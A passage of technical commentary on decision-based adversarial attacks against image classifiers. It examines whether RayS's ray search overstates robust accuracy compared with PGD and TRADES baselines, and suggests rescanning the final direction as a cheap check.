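The evidence supports this reply for ordinarily trained networks. In Chen and Gu's tests on such networks, PGD succeeded on every image. RayS succeeded on 100% of the MNIST images, 99.8% of the CIFAR-10 images, and 99.8% and 98.9% of the ImageNet images on two networks. So missed crossings and poor directions together lowered RayS's success rate by at most 1.1 percentage points at these budgets.

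However, this test is easy to pass because ordinary networks often have adversarial examples far inside the budget. A search can overstate the distance several times over and still succeed, so the success rates are weak evidence that the distances are accurate.

Adversarially trained networks are a harder test because more of their boundaries lie close to the perturbation budget. On the network with PGD adversarial training, RayS left a robust accuracy of 54.0%, while 100-step PGD left 50.6%. On the TRADES network, RayS left 57.3%, while the best attack in the comparison left 55.3%. RayS therefore overstated robust accuracy by at least 3.4 points on the first network and 2.0 on the second. Missed crossings could account for none, some or all of each gap, because RayS can also fail by searching poor directions.

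Later iterations did not close the gaps. Chen and Gu report that robust accuracy and the average distance were stable after about 10,000 iterations, although the attack could use up to 40,000 queries. They present this as convergence, but an attack stuck at a later crossing would produce the same plateau.

Whether an attack can correct a mistake depends on where it searches next. In the two-pixel example for RayS, the direction (1, −1) is adversarial from 1.6 to 2.4, and the attack rejects it at a radius of 3. If another direction reduced the best radius to 2, a new test of (1, −1) would succeed. With thousands of pixels, many more directions could reduce the radius, so such corrections are plausible. But RayS may not return to the same sign vector, because its later flips start from a different best direction. In the example with the disc and the half-plane, HopSkipJump returns to the wrong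 boundary every time.

The approximation should also become safer as the best radius shrinks. Kim and colleagues found no re-entries along FGSM rays up to 8/255 on networks with multi-step adversarial training. If other directions behave similarly, an unchanged label at 8/255 is good evidence that the boundary lies farther out.

The approximation is least reliable for networks with catastrophic overfitting, where re-entry within the budget can be common. An evaluator usually doesn't know in advance whether a new defence has this problem. Rescanning the final direction would help to find out, and it takes only 32 queries, less than 0.1% of the limit Chen and Gu set for each image.
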